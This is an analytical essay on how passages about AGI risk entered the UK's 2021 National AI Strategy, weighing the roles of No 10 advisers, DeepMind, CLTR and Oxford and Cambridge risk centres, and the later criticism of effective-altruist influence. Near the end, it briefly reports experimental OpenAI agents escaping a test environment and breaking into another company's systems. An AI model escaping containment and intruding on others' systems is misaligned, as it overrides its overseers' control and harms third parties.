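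The words "AI safety" in that promise do need explaining, but there is no public evidence that Vallance supplied them. The UK government's press release for the strategy quoted him on how AI could "fundamentally transform many aspects of the way we live and work", which he could have said whether or not he was concerned about AGI.

His predecessor, Sir Mark Walport, is a more interesting connection. Walport was chief scientific adviser in 2014, when the office's annual report included the chapter on existential risk by Ord and Beckstead. In 2021 he was a member of the AI Council, and he attended the September meeting. So at least one of the strategy's official advisers had been responsible for a government publication that discussed existential risk. But he may not have thought about the subject again in the following seven years, and the Roadmap that he and his colleagues produced doesn't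 mention it.

Among the security agencies, GCHQ is an unlikely source of the concern about AGI, because it had dismissed general intelligence as science fiction seven months before the strategy. Other agencies may have disagreed, and GCHQ's own specialists may have been less dismissive in private. The agencies or the Cabinet Office presumably agreed to the commitment to consider AI as a top-level security issue, since it concerned their work, but they could have done so without proposing it. The agencies do not normally publish their comments on other departments' documents, so the question may stay open for decades.

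### Advisers in Downing Street

The neuroscientist James Phillips gives the best testimony that someone near the top of government was worried about advanced AI. In January 2020 Dominic Cummings, then Boris Johnson's chief adviser, published a blog post inviting "weirdos and misfits" to work in No 10. Phillips started there on 15 April 2020, months after finishing his PhD.

Cummings left in November 2020, but Phillips stayed. Research Professional News' *James Phillips says funding agency must be protected from Treasury 'meddling'* dates his time as a special adviser from April 2020 to September 2022, which includes the whole period when officials are likely to have drafted the strategy. Special advisers are political appointees who work for a minister and, unlike civil servants, usually leave when the minister does. In Statecraft's interview *How to Build the British ARPA*, Phillips said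 he belonged to the No 10 Policy Unit and was also special adviser for science and technology to a secretary of state. He said people in such posts "essentially see everything that the ministers and the prime ministers see". If that is right, he probably saw the AI strategy before it was published and could have suggested changes.

Phillips described his concern in an article for The Spectator in October 2023, just before the government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. While he was in No 10, he wrote, his team often spoke to researchers at the forefront of AI and "grew increasingly concerned about what we heard". Researchers at technology companies thought they were much closer to superintelligence than the public discussion suggested. Some were frightened because they did not know how to control what they were building.

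This is direct evidence of a route that did not need the lobbying groups. The adviser is describing his own work, and he names company researchers as the people who alarmed him. The evidence is weaker on timing, because the conversations could have taken place at any point in his two and a half years in government. He also described them a year after he left, when the subject had become prominent and early concern reflected well on those who had shown it. The Spectator's *Should we fear AI?*, which introduces his later conversation with the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, mentions that he was a lead author of a report on AI by Tony Blair and William Hague. By then he had become a campaigner on the issue.

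The strategy's wording is hard to reconcile with what Phillips says he heard, because his contacts thought superintelligence might be close, while the drafters were wary of any such forecast. The strategy also contains nothing like the measures he recommended in 2023, such as a cap on the computing power used to train models and "kill switches" for dangerous ones. He may have asked for something stronger in 2021 that departments then weakened, or he may have reached these conclusions later. He doesn't appear to have claimed any part in the AGI passages.

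His account of the pandemic suggests how an adviser like him could change a policy. Before he started work, he spent about ten days phoning his contacts for unusual ideas and asking each to suggest others who thought differently. This led him to people who argued that testing large numbers of people quickly could matter more than using the most accurate test. By his account, officials resisted for months. In July 2020 he wrote a 20-page case, and Cummings summoned Vallance and other senior scientists, who agreed with it. A paragraph on AGI would have needed far less effort. But on testing Phillips had the help of a chief adviser who could call such a meeting, and Cummings had gone by the summer of 2021.

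Others connected to No 10 besides Phillips could have brought AGI into the draft. Logan Graham, of the No 10 data science team, attended the AI Council's September meeting as an observer, so the Prime Minister's staff were following the strategy closely then. The minutes record no comment from him, and he doesn't appear to have claimed a part in the wording. Ord had also advised the Prime Minister's Office, though it is unclear on what subjects.

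### DeepMind

DeepMind had more reason than any other British company to care how the government described AGI. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, were among those the AI Council thanked for their views on the Roadmap. Ibrahim had joined the Council by September 2021.

This access makes it more striking that the Roadmap omits AGI. Either DeepMind's executives did not raise the subject in 2020 or the Council decided to leave it out. Council members sat as individuals and did not formally represent their employers. Ibrahim attended the September meeting, but the minutes do not connect her with any particular part of the strategy.

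A company hoping to build AGI might have wanted the government to take AGI seriously, since that would make its work look important and its concern for safety look responsible. It would have had much less reason to want a passage that opens with failed predictions and compares its main goal to science fiction. DeepMind staff could still have talked to officials, and some may have been among the researchers who alarmed Phillips. In his article he named DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies aiming for superintelligence, but did not say which companies his informants worked for.

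### Were these separate routes?

Many of the same people appear in more than one of these accounts.

| Person | Connection with the AI Council | Other connection |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Thanked in the Roadmap | Wrote the book and co-wrote the article that the strategy cites on AGI |
| Sir Patrick Vallance | Thanked in the Roadmap; briefed the Council in May 2021 | Chief scientific adviser; worked with Phillips on COVID testing |
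| Sir Mark Walport | Member | Chief scientific adviser when Ord and Beckstead's chapter came out |
| Lila Ibrahim | Thanked in the Roadmap; later a member | DeepMind's chief operating officer |
| Logan Graham | Observer in September 2021 | No 10's data science team |

Russell matters most here because he directly links the Council's advisers to the AGI passages. An official looking for an authority on AGI could have found his name in the Roadmap's acknowledgements. But he was one of 32 people thanked there, and his book was well known, so the drafters could easily have come across it elsewhere. None of the 32 is listed with a post at CLTR or the three Oxford and Cambridge centres, although the Council had heard from more than 450 volunteers and did not name the rest.

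The overlaps affect how much credit the lobbying groups could deserve. Suppose, using invented figures, that No 10's advisers, the government scientists and DeepMind each had a 30% chance of getting AGI into the draft. If the three were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 66% (1 − 0.7³), and the passages would probably have appeared whatever the groups did. If all three relied on the same few researchers and would have succeeded or failed together, the chance would be only 30%. If those researchers were the ones at Oxford and Cambridge, the chance without them would be close to zero, even if an adviser or an official did the persuading.

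Phillips's account best fits the first or second of these possibilities, because he attributes his concern to people in companies. But companies and university centres had links with each other. Jade Leung of OpenAI, for instance, was on CLTR's board. A dated list of the researchers Phillips's team spoke to would show how far the two sets of advisers overlapped, but he doesn't seem to have published one.

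## What do the groups' own claims and the official records show?

Phillips wrote as someone who had worked inside No 10. The groups that lobbied from outside, their supporters and the charities that funded them also commented on the strategy. Few of them could have seen how officials wrote it, and most had a reason to present the groups as effective, or at least to stay on good terms with ministers. Some of the most useful evidence is what the people best placed to know did not claim.

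### The joint welcome from Oxford and Cambridge

When the strategy came out, Ord, a senior research fellow at FHI, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, executive director of CSER, issued a joint statement welcoming it. They found it "particularly pleasing" that the government had stressed the need for rigorous thinking about the longer-term challenges of AI. They praised the government for accepting a responsibility to anticipate and manage the risks. They didn't mention AGI, alignment or existential risk. They also didn't mention CLTR, *Future Proof* (of which Ord was the first author) or any advice that either centre had given.

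Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh listed four commitments they considered important: horizon scanning, progress monitoring, AI safety research and more computing capacity for academics. The list is close to what *Future Proof* had asked for. The strategy's promises on safety research and computing were much weaker, but Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh treated both as firm commitments and said the government "must now back up these commitments with required funding" in the Spending Review. They may simply have read the strategy optimistically, but crediting the government with more than it had promised was also a sensible way to ask for money.

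They were "delighted" that the government would work with leading researchers to advance AI safely and mitigate catastrophic risks. The strategy makes this promise in two versions, and they echoed the milder one. They also offered the help of their own centres, which they described as two of the leading institutions in the field.

Neither of them claimed credit for the AGI passages, but they would have had good reason to keep quiet even if one of them had supplied the text word for word. They wanted funding and a part in the work that followed, and officials who take advice in private don't usually like to read about it afterwards. Ord was well placed to know, so a claim of credit from him would have been good evidence, but his silence is only very weak evidence that there was no credit to claim.

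### Claims and reactions on the Effective Altruism Forum

The plainest claim of credit is in an answer on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its author wrote that *Future Proof* "has influenced UK government policy at the highest levels", and gave as an example that the National AI Strategy "ends with a section on AGI risk".

The answer is slightly wrong about the second AGI passage, which ends the governance chapter, not the strategy. The larger problem is that its only evidence is the strategy itself. The author mentions no meeting, official or draft, and does not say how they knew. Somebody with a connection to CLTR or the Office for AI might have had better grounds for the claim. Readers have only the order of events and the similarities between the two texts to go on, and most of those similarities have other plausible explanations.

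The CSER researcher who commented under the parliamentary group's 2021 report was more cautious. The comment credited the whole network of groups but did not mention AI, so it could be right even if the groups had nothing to do with the AI strategy.

Forum readers who discussed the strategy when it appeared were pleased and somewhat surprised. One thought it was great that the government had explicitly put AGI safety and catastrophic risks on its agenda. Another, who had not finished reading it, was impressed by "the quality input the UK government has clearly received", but wondered whether this was normal for a British strategy document.

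The reader who praised the input and the person who wrote the answer both inferred outside advice from the quality or content of the text. Neither said whose advice they thought it was. If people in the movement had generally known that CLTR or FHI was behind the passages, one might expect somebody to have mentioned it. But anyone who had dealt with the Office for AI had reason to be discreet on a public website.

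### What CLTR and its funders claimed

The fullest outside assessment of CLTR is Founders Pledge's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, a recommendation to donors that came out in August 2023. It credits CLTR with a "proven track record of influencing UK policy on extreme risks" and lists the policy changes to which CLTR had contributed:

- On AI, the Ministry of Defence's AI strategy, which mentions AI as a potential extreme risk and proposes safety measures.
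- On biosecurity, the government's refreshed strategy of 2023, which Founders Pledge said had relied on CLTR's expertise and network.
- On risk management, a longer time horizon for the classified national risk assessment, which went from two years to five, and a new exercise to identify longer-term risks.

The National AI Strategy is not on the list. That is surprising if CLTR believed it had got AGI into the strategy, which mentions extreme risks from AI, came from the centre of the government's AI policy, and would have suited the donors at least as well as the defence document. Founders Pledge may have preferred a more recent example, or one for which CLTR could show which recommendations the ministry had adopted. The omission is still weak evidence against a large role for CLTR, since a funder would normally use the best examples when explaining why a think tank is worth supporting.

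The defence claim also fits what is known about *Future Proof*. The National AI Strategy took up none of the report's three requests to the Ministry of Defence, which published its own AI strategy in June 2022. According to a Founders Pledge profile, CLTR advised the ministry on that strategy and the ministry adopted many of its recommendations. CLTR may therefore have had more success with the defence strategy than with the national one, although the profile doesn't say which of the recommendations were in *Future Proof*.

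Founders Pledge probably relied heavily on CLTR for its information. It had earlier overstated to donors how many parliamentarians attended the launch of the parliamentary group's risk paper. Several organisations can also say they "contributed to" the same decision. weeatquince lists the move from two years to five among the points that the parliamentary group's paper had raised, and credits CLTR with part of the work of getting the government to act. The two accounts are compatible only because neither organisation claims the whole change.

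He also thinks impact reports on policy are often "extremely vague", and that funders should do more to demand better ones. Such reports are also less independent than they look. For example, the EA Infrastructure Fund, which gave CLTR $100,000 in the spring of 2021, shows its assessments to grantees before publishing them. Its verdict on CLTR was favourable but modest, and it described the $100,000 as a preliminary grant while it considered whether to give more. It published this assessment on 3 June 2021, the day after *Future Proof* appeared, so it couldn't have covered any effect of that report.

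CLTR's other donors gave much more. By June 2022 the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given it over $2.8 million, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*. In August 2024 the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended £4 million over three years (Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience*). General support funds an organisation's future work, so these donors, who evidently thought well of CLTR, need not have believed that it wrote two passages in 2021.

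CLTR has been restrained in at least one public statement about its record. Longterm Wiki's *2023 Annual Report* reproduces the notice CLTR published to launch that report in November 2024. CLTR called 2023 a "pivotal year" for influencing resilience to extreme risks and said that Britain had become a world leader in AI safety. It didn't say it had caused this or mention the 2021 strategy, though a short notice is an unlikely place for a detailed claim.

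Founders Pledge described the same progress similarly when it granted CLTR another $100,000 in 2026. It wrote that "the UK" had spent years and considerable political capital building its AI safety institutions, which Founders Pledge thought were now at risk because political support had weakened.

### How much weight the statements can bear

To be useful evidence, a statement has to be about the AGI passages. It is stronger if the speaker could have known what persuaded the drafters and had little to gain by making the statement. None of the statements meets all three criteria well.

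| Speaker | Claim about the AI strategy | Access to the drafting | Interest | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh | None; they welcomed it | Possibly some, through contacts in government | Wanted funding and a part in the work | Very little, as they would probably have said the same either way |
| Author of the Forum answer | *Future Proof* influenced it | Not stated | Not stated | Little beyond the published texts |
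| CSER commenter | None specifically | Possibly second-hand, through colleagues | Belonged to a group receiving the credit | Little, because the claim is not about AI |
| Founders Pledge | None; it lists other policies | Second-hand, through CLTR | Was recommending CLTR to donors | Slight evidence against a large role for CLTR |
| Brian and Hilton | None; they list other policies | Possibly some, through civil servants | Had to show results to funders | Slight evidence against a direct role for the parliamentary group |

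The only person who made an explicit claim about the strategy gave no sign of having seen the drafting. The people with the best contacts made no claim, which could mean either that the groups had little influence or that they had influence and were being tactful. The two omissions by people who were trying to show results are more informative, because leaving out a success would have weakened their case, and they had openly listed other successes with officials.

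Statements from officials would be better evidence. The groups have obtained such statements before, from Govett of DCMS about the data ethics body and from the Deputy National Security Adviser about the Integrated Review, but neither was about the AI strategy.

### What official records cover

The meeting lists that departments publish every quarter are the obvious place to look for contact between the groups and government. They cover meetings that ministers and permanent secretaries (each department's most senior officials) hold with outside organisations. An entry usually gives the date or month, the organisation and a few words on the purpose. If an entry recorded that the digital secretary met CLTR in July 2021 "to discuss AI", it would prove that CLTR had an opportunity to raise AGI, but not that it did so or that anyone acted on it.

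A missing entry would prove even less. The head of the Office for AI and the officials who wrote the strategy ranked well below a permanent secretary, so they could have met CLTR every week without appearing in the lists. For special advisers such as Phillips, departments at that time published only their meetings with senior people in the media. The lists also leave out emails, comments on a shared document and conversations after a seminar.

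CLTR was best placed to have these kinds of contact. According to CSER's page *Sophie Dannreuther*, CLTR's co-founder had worked across seven government departments and helped to set up HIPE, a grassroots organisation in government. Someone with that background could have found out from a former colleague who was drafting the AI strategy, and offered to send them a paragraph. There is no evidence that she did, but the published lists would not show it if she had.

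The statutory register of lobbyists has a similar gap. It covers only consultants who contact ministers or permanent secretaries on behalf of paying clients, so a think tank or university researcher who speaks for their own organisation doesn't have to register.

MPs and peers can ask ministers whether a department met a particular group. The minister must reply but can refer to the published lists, or say that finding the answer would cost too much. If asked who proposed a paragraph, the minister could also give the "safe space" reply that Oppong-Asare gave in 2025.

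The Freedom of Information Act is more promising, since anyone can use it to ask for documents, including drafts and emails. The government can withhold information about policymaking, but only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the interest in disclosure. The case for secrecy is weaker for a strategy published five years ago than for one that officials are still writing. Still, departments commonly remove the names of junior officials, and they can refuse a request that would take more than about 24 hours of work. Anything the security agencies supplied is exempt whatever the public interest, which could matter for a passage that calls AI a top-level security issue. A request for comments made between June and September 2021 on the section "AI risk, safety, and long-term development" would be narrow enough to have some chance of success.

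The Act also applies to universities, so Oxford and Cambridge would have to consider a request for FHI's or CSER's correspondence with the Office for AI. They could not use the exemption for government policy-making, which is available only to government bodies. Oxford may no longer have all of FHI's emails, since the institute closed in 2024. CLTR is a private organisation and has no duty to release anything.

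Even people who know Whitehall well have trouble seeing what it does. In 2025, weeatquince reviewed the parliamentary group's successes and found it hard to judge how far risk assessment had improved, because much of the work was "behind closed doors". It is much harder to find out who suggested a sentence than to find the policy changes he was looking for, which usually leave some public trace.

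### What would settle the question

A dated draft with comments would be the best evidence, since a date alone would only narrow the possibilities. If a version from before 2 June 2021 already had the sentence on non-aligned AGI, *Future Proof* didn't put it there, though its authors might have talked to the drafters earlier. If the sentence first appeared in August, with a note saying that it came from CLTR, No 10 or an official's reading of Russell's book, the immediate source would be clear.

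Drafts would also show what officials removed. Comparing the published strategy with the groups' requests can't show whether an earlier version included a scheme for placing experts in government, or a stronger warning that another department struck out. If one did, the groups would have had more effect on the Office for AI than the final text suggests.

The other decisive evidence would be an account from a named person who drafted the passages. An official who credited a lobbying group would be fairly believable, since civil servants are supposed to weigh outside advice impartially and gain nothing by admitting they copied it. An account given now, like Phillips's, could be distorted by hindsight, so an email from 2021 would be better. A junior drafter, though, may know only that a manager asked for a section on AGI, not why.

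None of the people who have credited the groups cites either kind of evidence. If a freedom of information request doesn't produce the drafts, the next opportunity is at the end of 2041, when the twenty-year exemption for policy-making lapses for documents from 2021. The National Archives will have the drafts only if officials select them for preservation.

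## Was the groups' influence a problem?

Since 2023, several critics have argued that the groups have too much influence on British AI policy, whatever their part in the 2021 strategy. They say a small network with shared funders and philosophy drew ministers' attention to speculative dangers and away from the harm AI does now or the money Britain could make from it.

The philosophy is effective altruism, whose followers use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. According to New Humanist's *A dangerous calculation*, Ord founded it at Oxford with the philosopher William MacAskill, and in 2009 they set up what is now the Centre for Effective Altruism. Followers often compare causes by expected value, the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion lives has an expected value of 8,000 lives, so it would outrank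 a project certain to save 5,000. Longtermists, many of whom are also effective altruists, give great weight to people who might live in the far future, which makes preventing extinction look even more valuable. The weakness of this method is that nobody can measure the chance that a particular paper or meeting will prevent a catastrophe.

The description fits the groups of 2021 fairly well, since they shared donors such as Tallinn, but it fits some people better than others. Haydn Belfield of CSER calls himself an effective altruist, while Luke Kemp, a research affiliate there, does not.

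### The criticism of the 2023 summit

In its March 2023 white paper on AI regulation, the government dismissed existential risk as "high impact, low probability". By September the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, had begun to talk about existential risk in speeches, set up a taskforce on the most advanced AI and announced an international safety summit at Bletchley Park. Journalists who then looked into his advisers found that donors linked to effective altruism had funded three of the taskforce's four newest partners. They also reported that CLTR had presented a paper on regulating the most powerful models to the Prime Minister's advisers. CLTR had worked on the paper with the Centre for the Governance of AI and with staff from DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft.

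Critics that autumn had different complaints. Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, called the talk of existential risk "a really dangerous distraction" from the harms of existing systems. Andrea Miotti of Conjecture, an AI safety company, thought effective altruists had become too subservient to the companies building AI. Kemp worried about existential risk organisations placing their staff in government, since researchers with such close ties could not be trusted to be objective as regulators or scholars.

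Others thought the government was neglecting growth. ITPro's *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'* quotes think-tank analysts Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar, who called the summit's focus "expedient but misguided" and wanted future meetings to consider how to speed up the use of AI. The crudest criticism came from the online magazine spiked (2023), which claimed that "the weirdos have captured Westminster" and blamed Silicon Valley billionaires' money.

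The most authoritative criticism came in February 2024, in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). The committee wanted the government to pay more attention to opportunities and to near-term dangers such as cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation. ITPro reported that it thought the government's "apocalyptic concerns about threats to human existence" were exaggerated. The committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, attributed the predictions of apocalypse to "some of the tech firms" and feared that ministers would respond with rules that shut out smaller competitors. SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024) describes the committee's warning about regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it, as a concern about the race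 to dominate the market. Blaming companies for the fear of AI was a different charge from blaming charities and university centres.

Two years earlier, the Lords committee on risk had given nearly the opposite advice, complaining that ministers prepared too little for unlikely but severe events.

### Critics since 2025

More recent critics mostly write about the movement as a whole or about the United States. A 2025 position paper from AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, accepts the need to consider long-term risks but objects that longtermism and effective altruism receive "outsized resources", partly because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions. On the American left, The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* similarly argues that the philosophy can give wealthy patrons an excuse to pursue money and power. On the right, *How Effective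 Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation by the student paper The Stanford Review, alleges a planned campaign for government limits on AI development. Tallinn is one of the few people who appear in both that account and the history of the British groups.

These charges are hard to reconcile. Miotti thought effective altruists were too close to AI companies, while The Stanford Review accuses them of trying to slow those companies down. Both could be partly right, because the movement has people on each side. An Economist editorial, reprinted in the Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, points out that effective altruists helped start OpenAI and Anthropic to control a dangerous technology, and probably sped it up by creating more competition.

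Dunn (2026), the main British critic of that year, argues in *The silent coup*, a New Statesman article based on dozens of interviews, that AI companies and their supporters have captured Westminster. He doesn't blame effective altruism at all. His evidence is mostly about the use of AI in government and the hope that it will save money. He describes a cabinet meeting in November 2024 at which Demis Hassabis told ministers how AI could transform the state. If ministers were then listening mainly to people who promised growth, the safety groups' influence on them was not very strong or did not last.

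### How much of this applies to 2021

Hardly any of this criticism is about the National AI Strategy. The journalists who traced the network's money in 2023 started from that year's policy change, and Kemp told them only that the movement had been gaining political influence for some time. The Lords committee was examining the government's response to large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, which was released more than a year after the strategy. Dunn doesn't mention the strategy.

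He does report one relevant incident from 2021. James Phillips, then an adviser in No 10, warned a group of MPs that AI models could carry somebody else's politics, and one MP asked him, "What's AI?" Phillips's own account left open whether he was worried about advanced AI before the strategy came out. This incident makes it a little more likely that he was, though his warning concerned political bias rather than non-aligned AGI.

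A critic could still extend the argument back to 2021, since the shared funding and the overlap in staff already existed, but it would be harder to show that the AGI passages took attention or money away from anything else. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, concludes that the strategy's regulatory focus remained mainly on bias, lack of transparency and disruption to jobs. All three work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Markus Anderljung contributed to the AI chapter of *Future Proof*, so they are not neutral. But the strategy's stated priorities and its unfunded promises on long-term risk support their conclusion. If the groups had captured AI policy in 2021, they gained very little from it, since the white paper eighteen months later mentioned existential risk in a single phrase.

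The people around the Prime Minister also had some interest in advanced AI before CLTR existed. Dunn reports that Dominic Cummings wore an OpenAI T-shirt on his first day in No 10 in July 2019. Ritchie and colleagues quote a speech to the UN later that year in which Boris Johnson wondered whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future". The Oxford and Cambridge centres were already well known by then, so neither example rules out their influence, though Johnson's line probably owes more to films.

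### What the groups' defenders can say

*Future Proof* was a public document with named authors, and it gave costs for most of its requests. Critics had almost four months to respond to its proposals before the strategy came out. This is good evidence against a secret campaign, but it covers only part of what the groups did. CLTR's 2023 presentation to No 10 became public because journalists saw a CLTR memo. Similar contacts in 2021 could have left no public record.

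Defenders can also point out that everyone lobbies. Dunn found more than £476 million in government contracts for consultancy related to AI, mostly since 2022, and 60 peers with a declarable interest in an AI company. Sunak now advises Microsoft and Anthropic, and the former chancellor George Osborne works for OpenAI. The contracts are a measure of commercial interest, not of spending on lobbying. Still, companies had far more at stake than CLTR, and some of them opposed the emphasis on safety. A former official remembers Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, complaining about it before the summit.

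That comparison covers how much influence the groups had, but not the critics' worry about how alike they were. Competing lobbyists are some protection only if officials can judge between them. One of Dunn's sources said that senior officials in the science department created in 2023 "outsourced technical understanding to universities and institutions". In a department like that, a few well-prepared researchers who all know one another could have a lot of influence without doing anything improper. *Future Proof* had asked for technical experts inside government, which might have reduced the problem, or made it worse if most applicants came from the same network.

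Another answer, for 2023, is that ministers heard the warning from other people. Executives from OpenAI and Anthropic told the White House that they did not fully understand their own models, and the No 10 adviser Henry de Zoete arranged the same briefing for the British government. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern AI, took his concerns to a Cabinet Office minister. Belfield, whose colleagues had petitioned the government for years, doubted that they had become any better at it. "I just think the world's gotten worse," he said. His account is modest, but a lobbyist accused of having too much influence has reason to play it down.

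The defenders' best argument in 2026 is that AI has advanced quickly. The Economist's leader calls effective altruists' record of predicting this "impressive" and says many recent incidents resemble scenarios from their old blog posts. In July 2026, for instance, experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Nobody at OpenAI had intended this, so it is a real but limited example of the problem alignment researchers had described.

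British ministers' views have changed too. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a 10 Downing Street press release of December 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham says the most advanced models are improving "much faster than anyone expected". He had received a letter from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests such models. According to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relays a press report of the letter, the institute found no reliable evidence that existing methods could control much more powerful systems.

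This makes the 2021 warning look more sensible than it did at the time. But the institute is not fully independent of the groups, because its vice-chair, Jade Leung, contributed to *Future Proof*. Burnham also acted just after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that he suspected involved AI, and cyberattacks were among the near-term dangers that the Lords committee had wanted the government to put first. Even if the groups were right, ministers might still have needed to hear from a wider range of people.

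### People who later worked in government

Three contributors to the AI chapter of *Future Proof* have since had government roles or been close to taking one.

| Contributor | Position in June 2021 | Government role | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung | OpenAI; CLTR board member | Chief technology officer, AI Security Institute | In post by August 2025; left at the end of September 2026 |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI; CLTR board member | Prime Minister's adviser on AI | 15 August 2025 to the end of September 2026 |
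| Jade Leung | OpenAI; CLTR board member | Vice-chair of the institute; security adviser to the AI Taskforce | Announced 23 September 2026 |
| Jess Whittlestone | CSER | Secondment to the science department, one day a week | In preparation in August 2023, when she worked for CLTR |
| Markus Anderljung | Centre for the Governance of AI | Specialist adviser, Cabinet Office | Before September 2023 |

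Leung's appointment was by far the most senior. The government's announcement, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025), said she would report directly to the Prime Minister and the science secretary. She gave up the post for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), which promised a successor "in due course". EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026) reported that Burnham was still looking for one on 22 October. The government does not appear to have announced anyone by early December.

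Critics can fairly cite these appointments as evidence of the network's standing since 2023, but Leung's work doesn't fit the claim that the network steered ministers away from economic benefit. Her job as adviser was to help Britain gain from AI as well as prepare for it, and the AI minister thanked her for establishing zones for new data centres.

The appointments are much weaker evidence about 2021. Leung became the Prime Minister's adviser almost four years after the strategy, under a different party. By then the government wanted people who understood the most advanced AI, and few people had worked on its risks for long. Someone who had done so at OpenAI was a strong candidate whether or not any official had read *Future Proof*. Judging by successful careers is also misleading, because nobody examines the later jobs of people who lobbied on AI in 2021 and then left the field.

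Leung's appointment is only weak evidence that the groups influenced the strategy. Suppose, using invented figures, that she had a 60% chance of a senior government post if the groups had shaped the strategy, perhaps because officials would have remembered them, and a 50% chance if they had not. Her appointment is then 1.2 times as likely with influence as without it. A reader who initially put the chance of influence at 30% should raise it to about 34%.

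A government job in the summer of 2021 would be much stronger evidence, since it could have let someone from the groups see the draft. The most important appointment to date is therefore Anderljung's at the Cabinet Office. Press coverage in 2023 called him a former adviser there but gave no dates.
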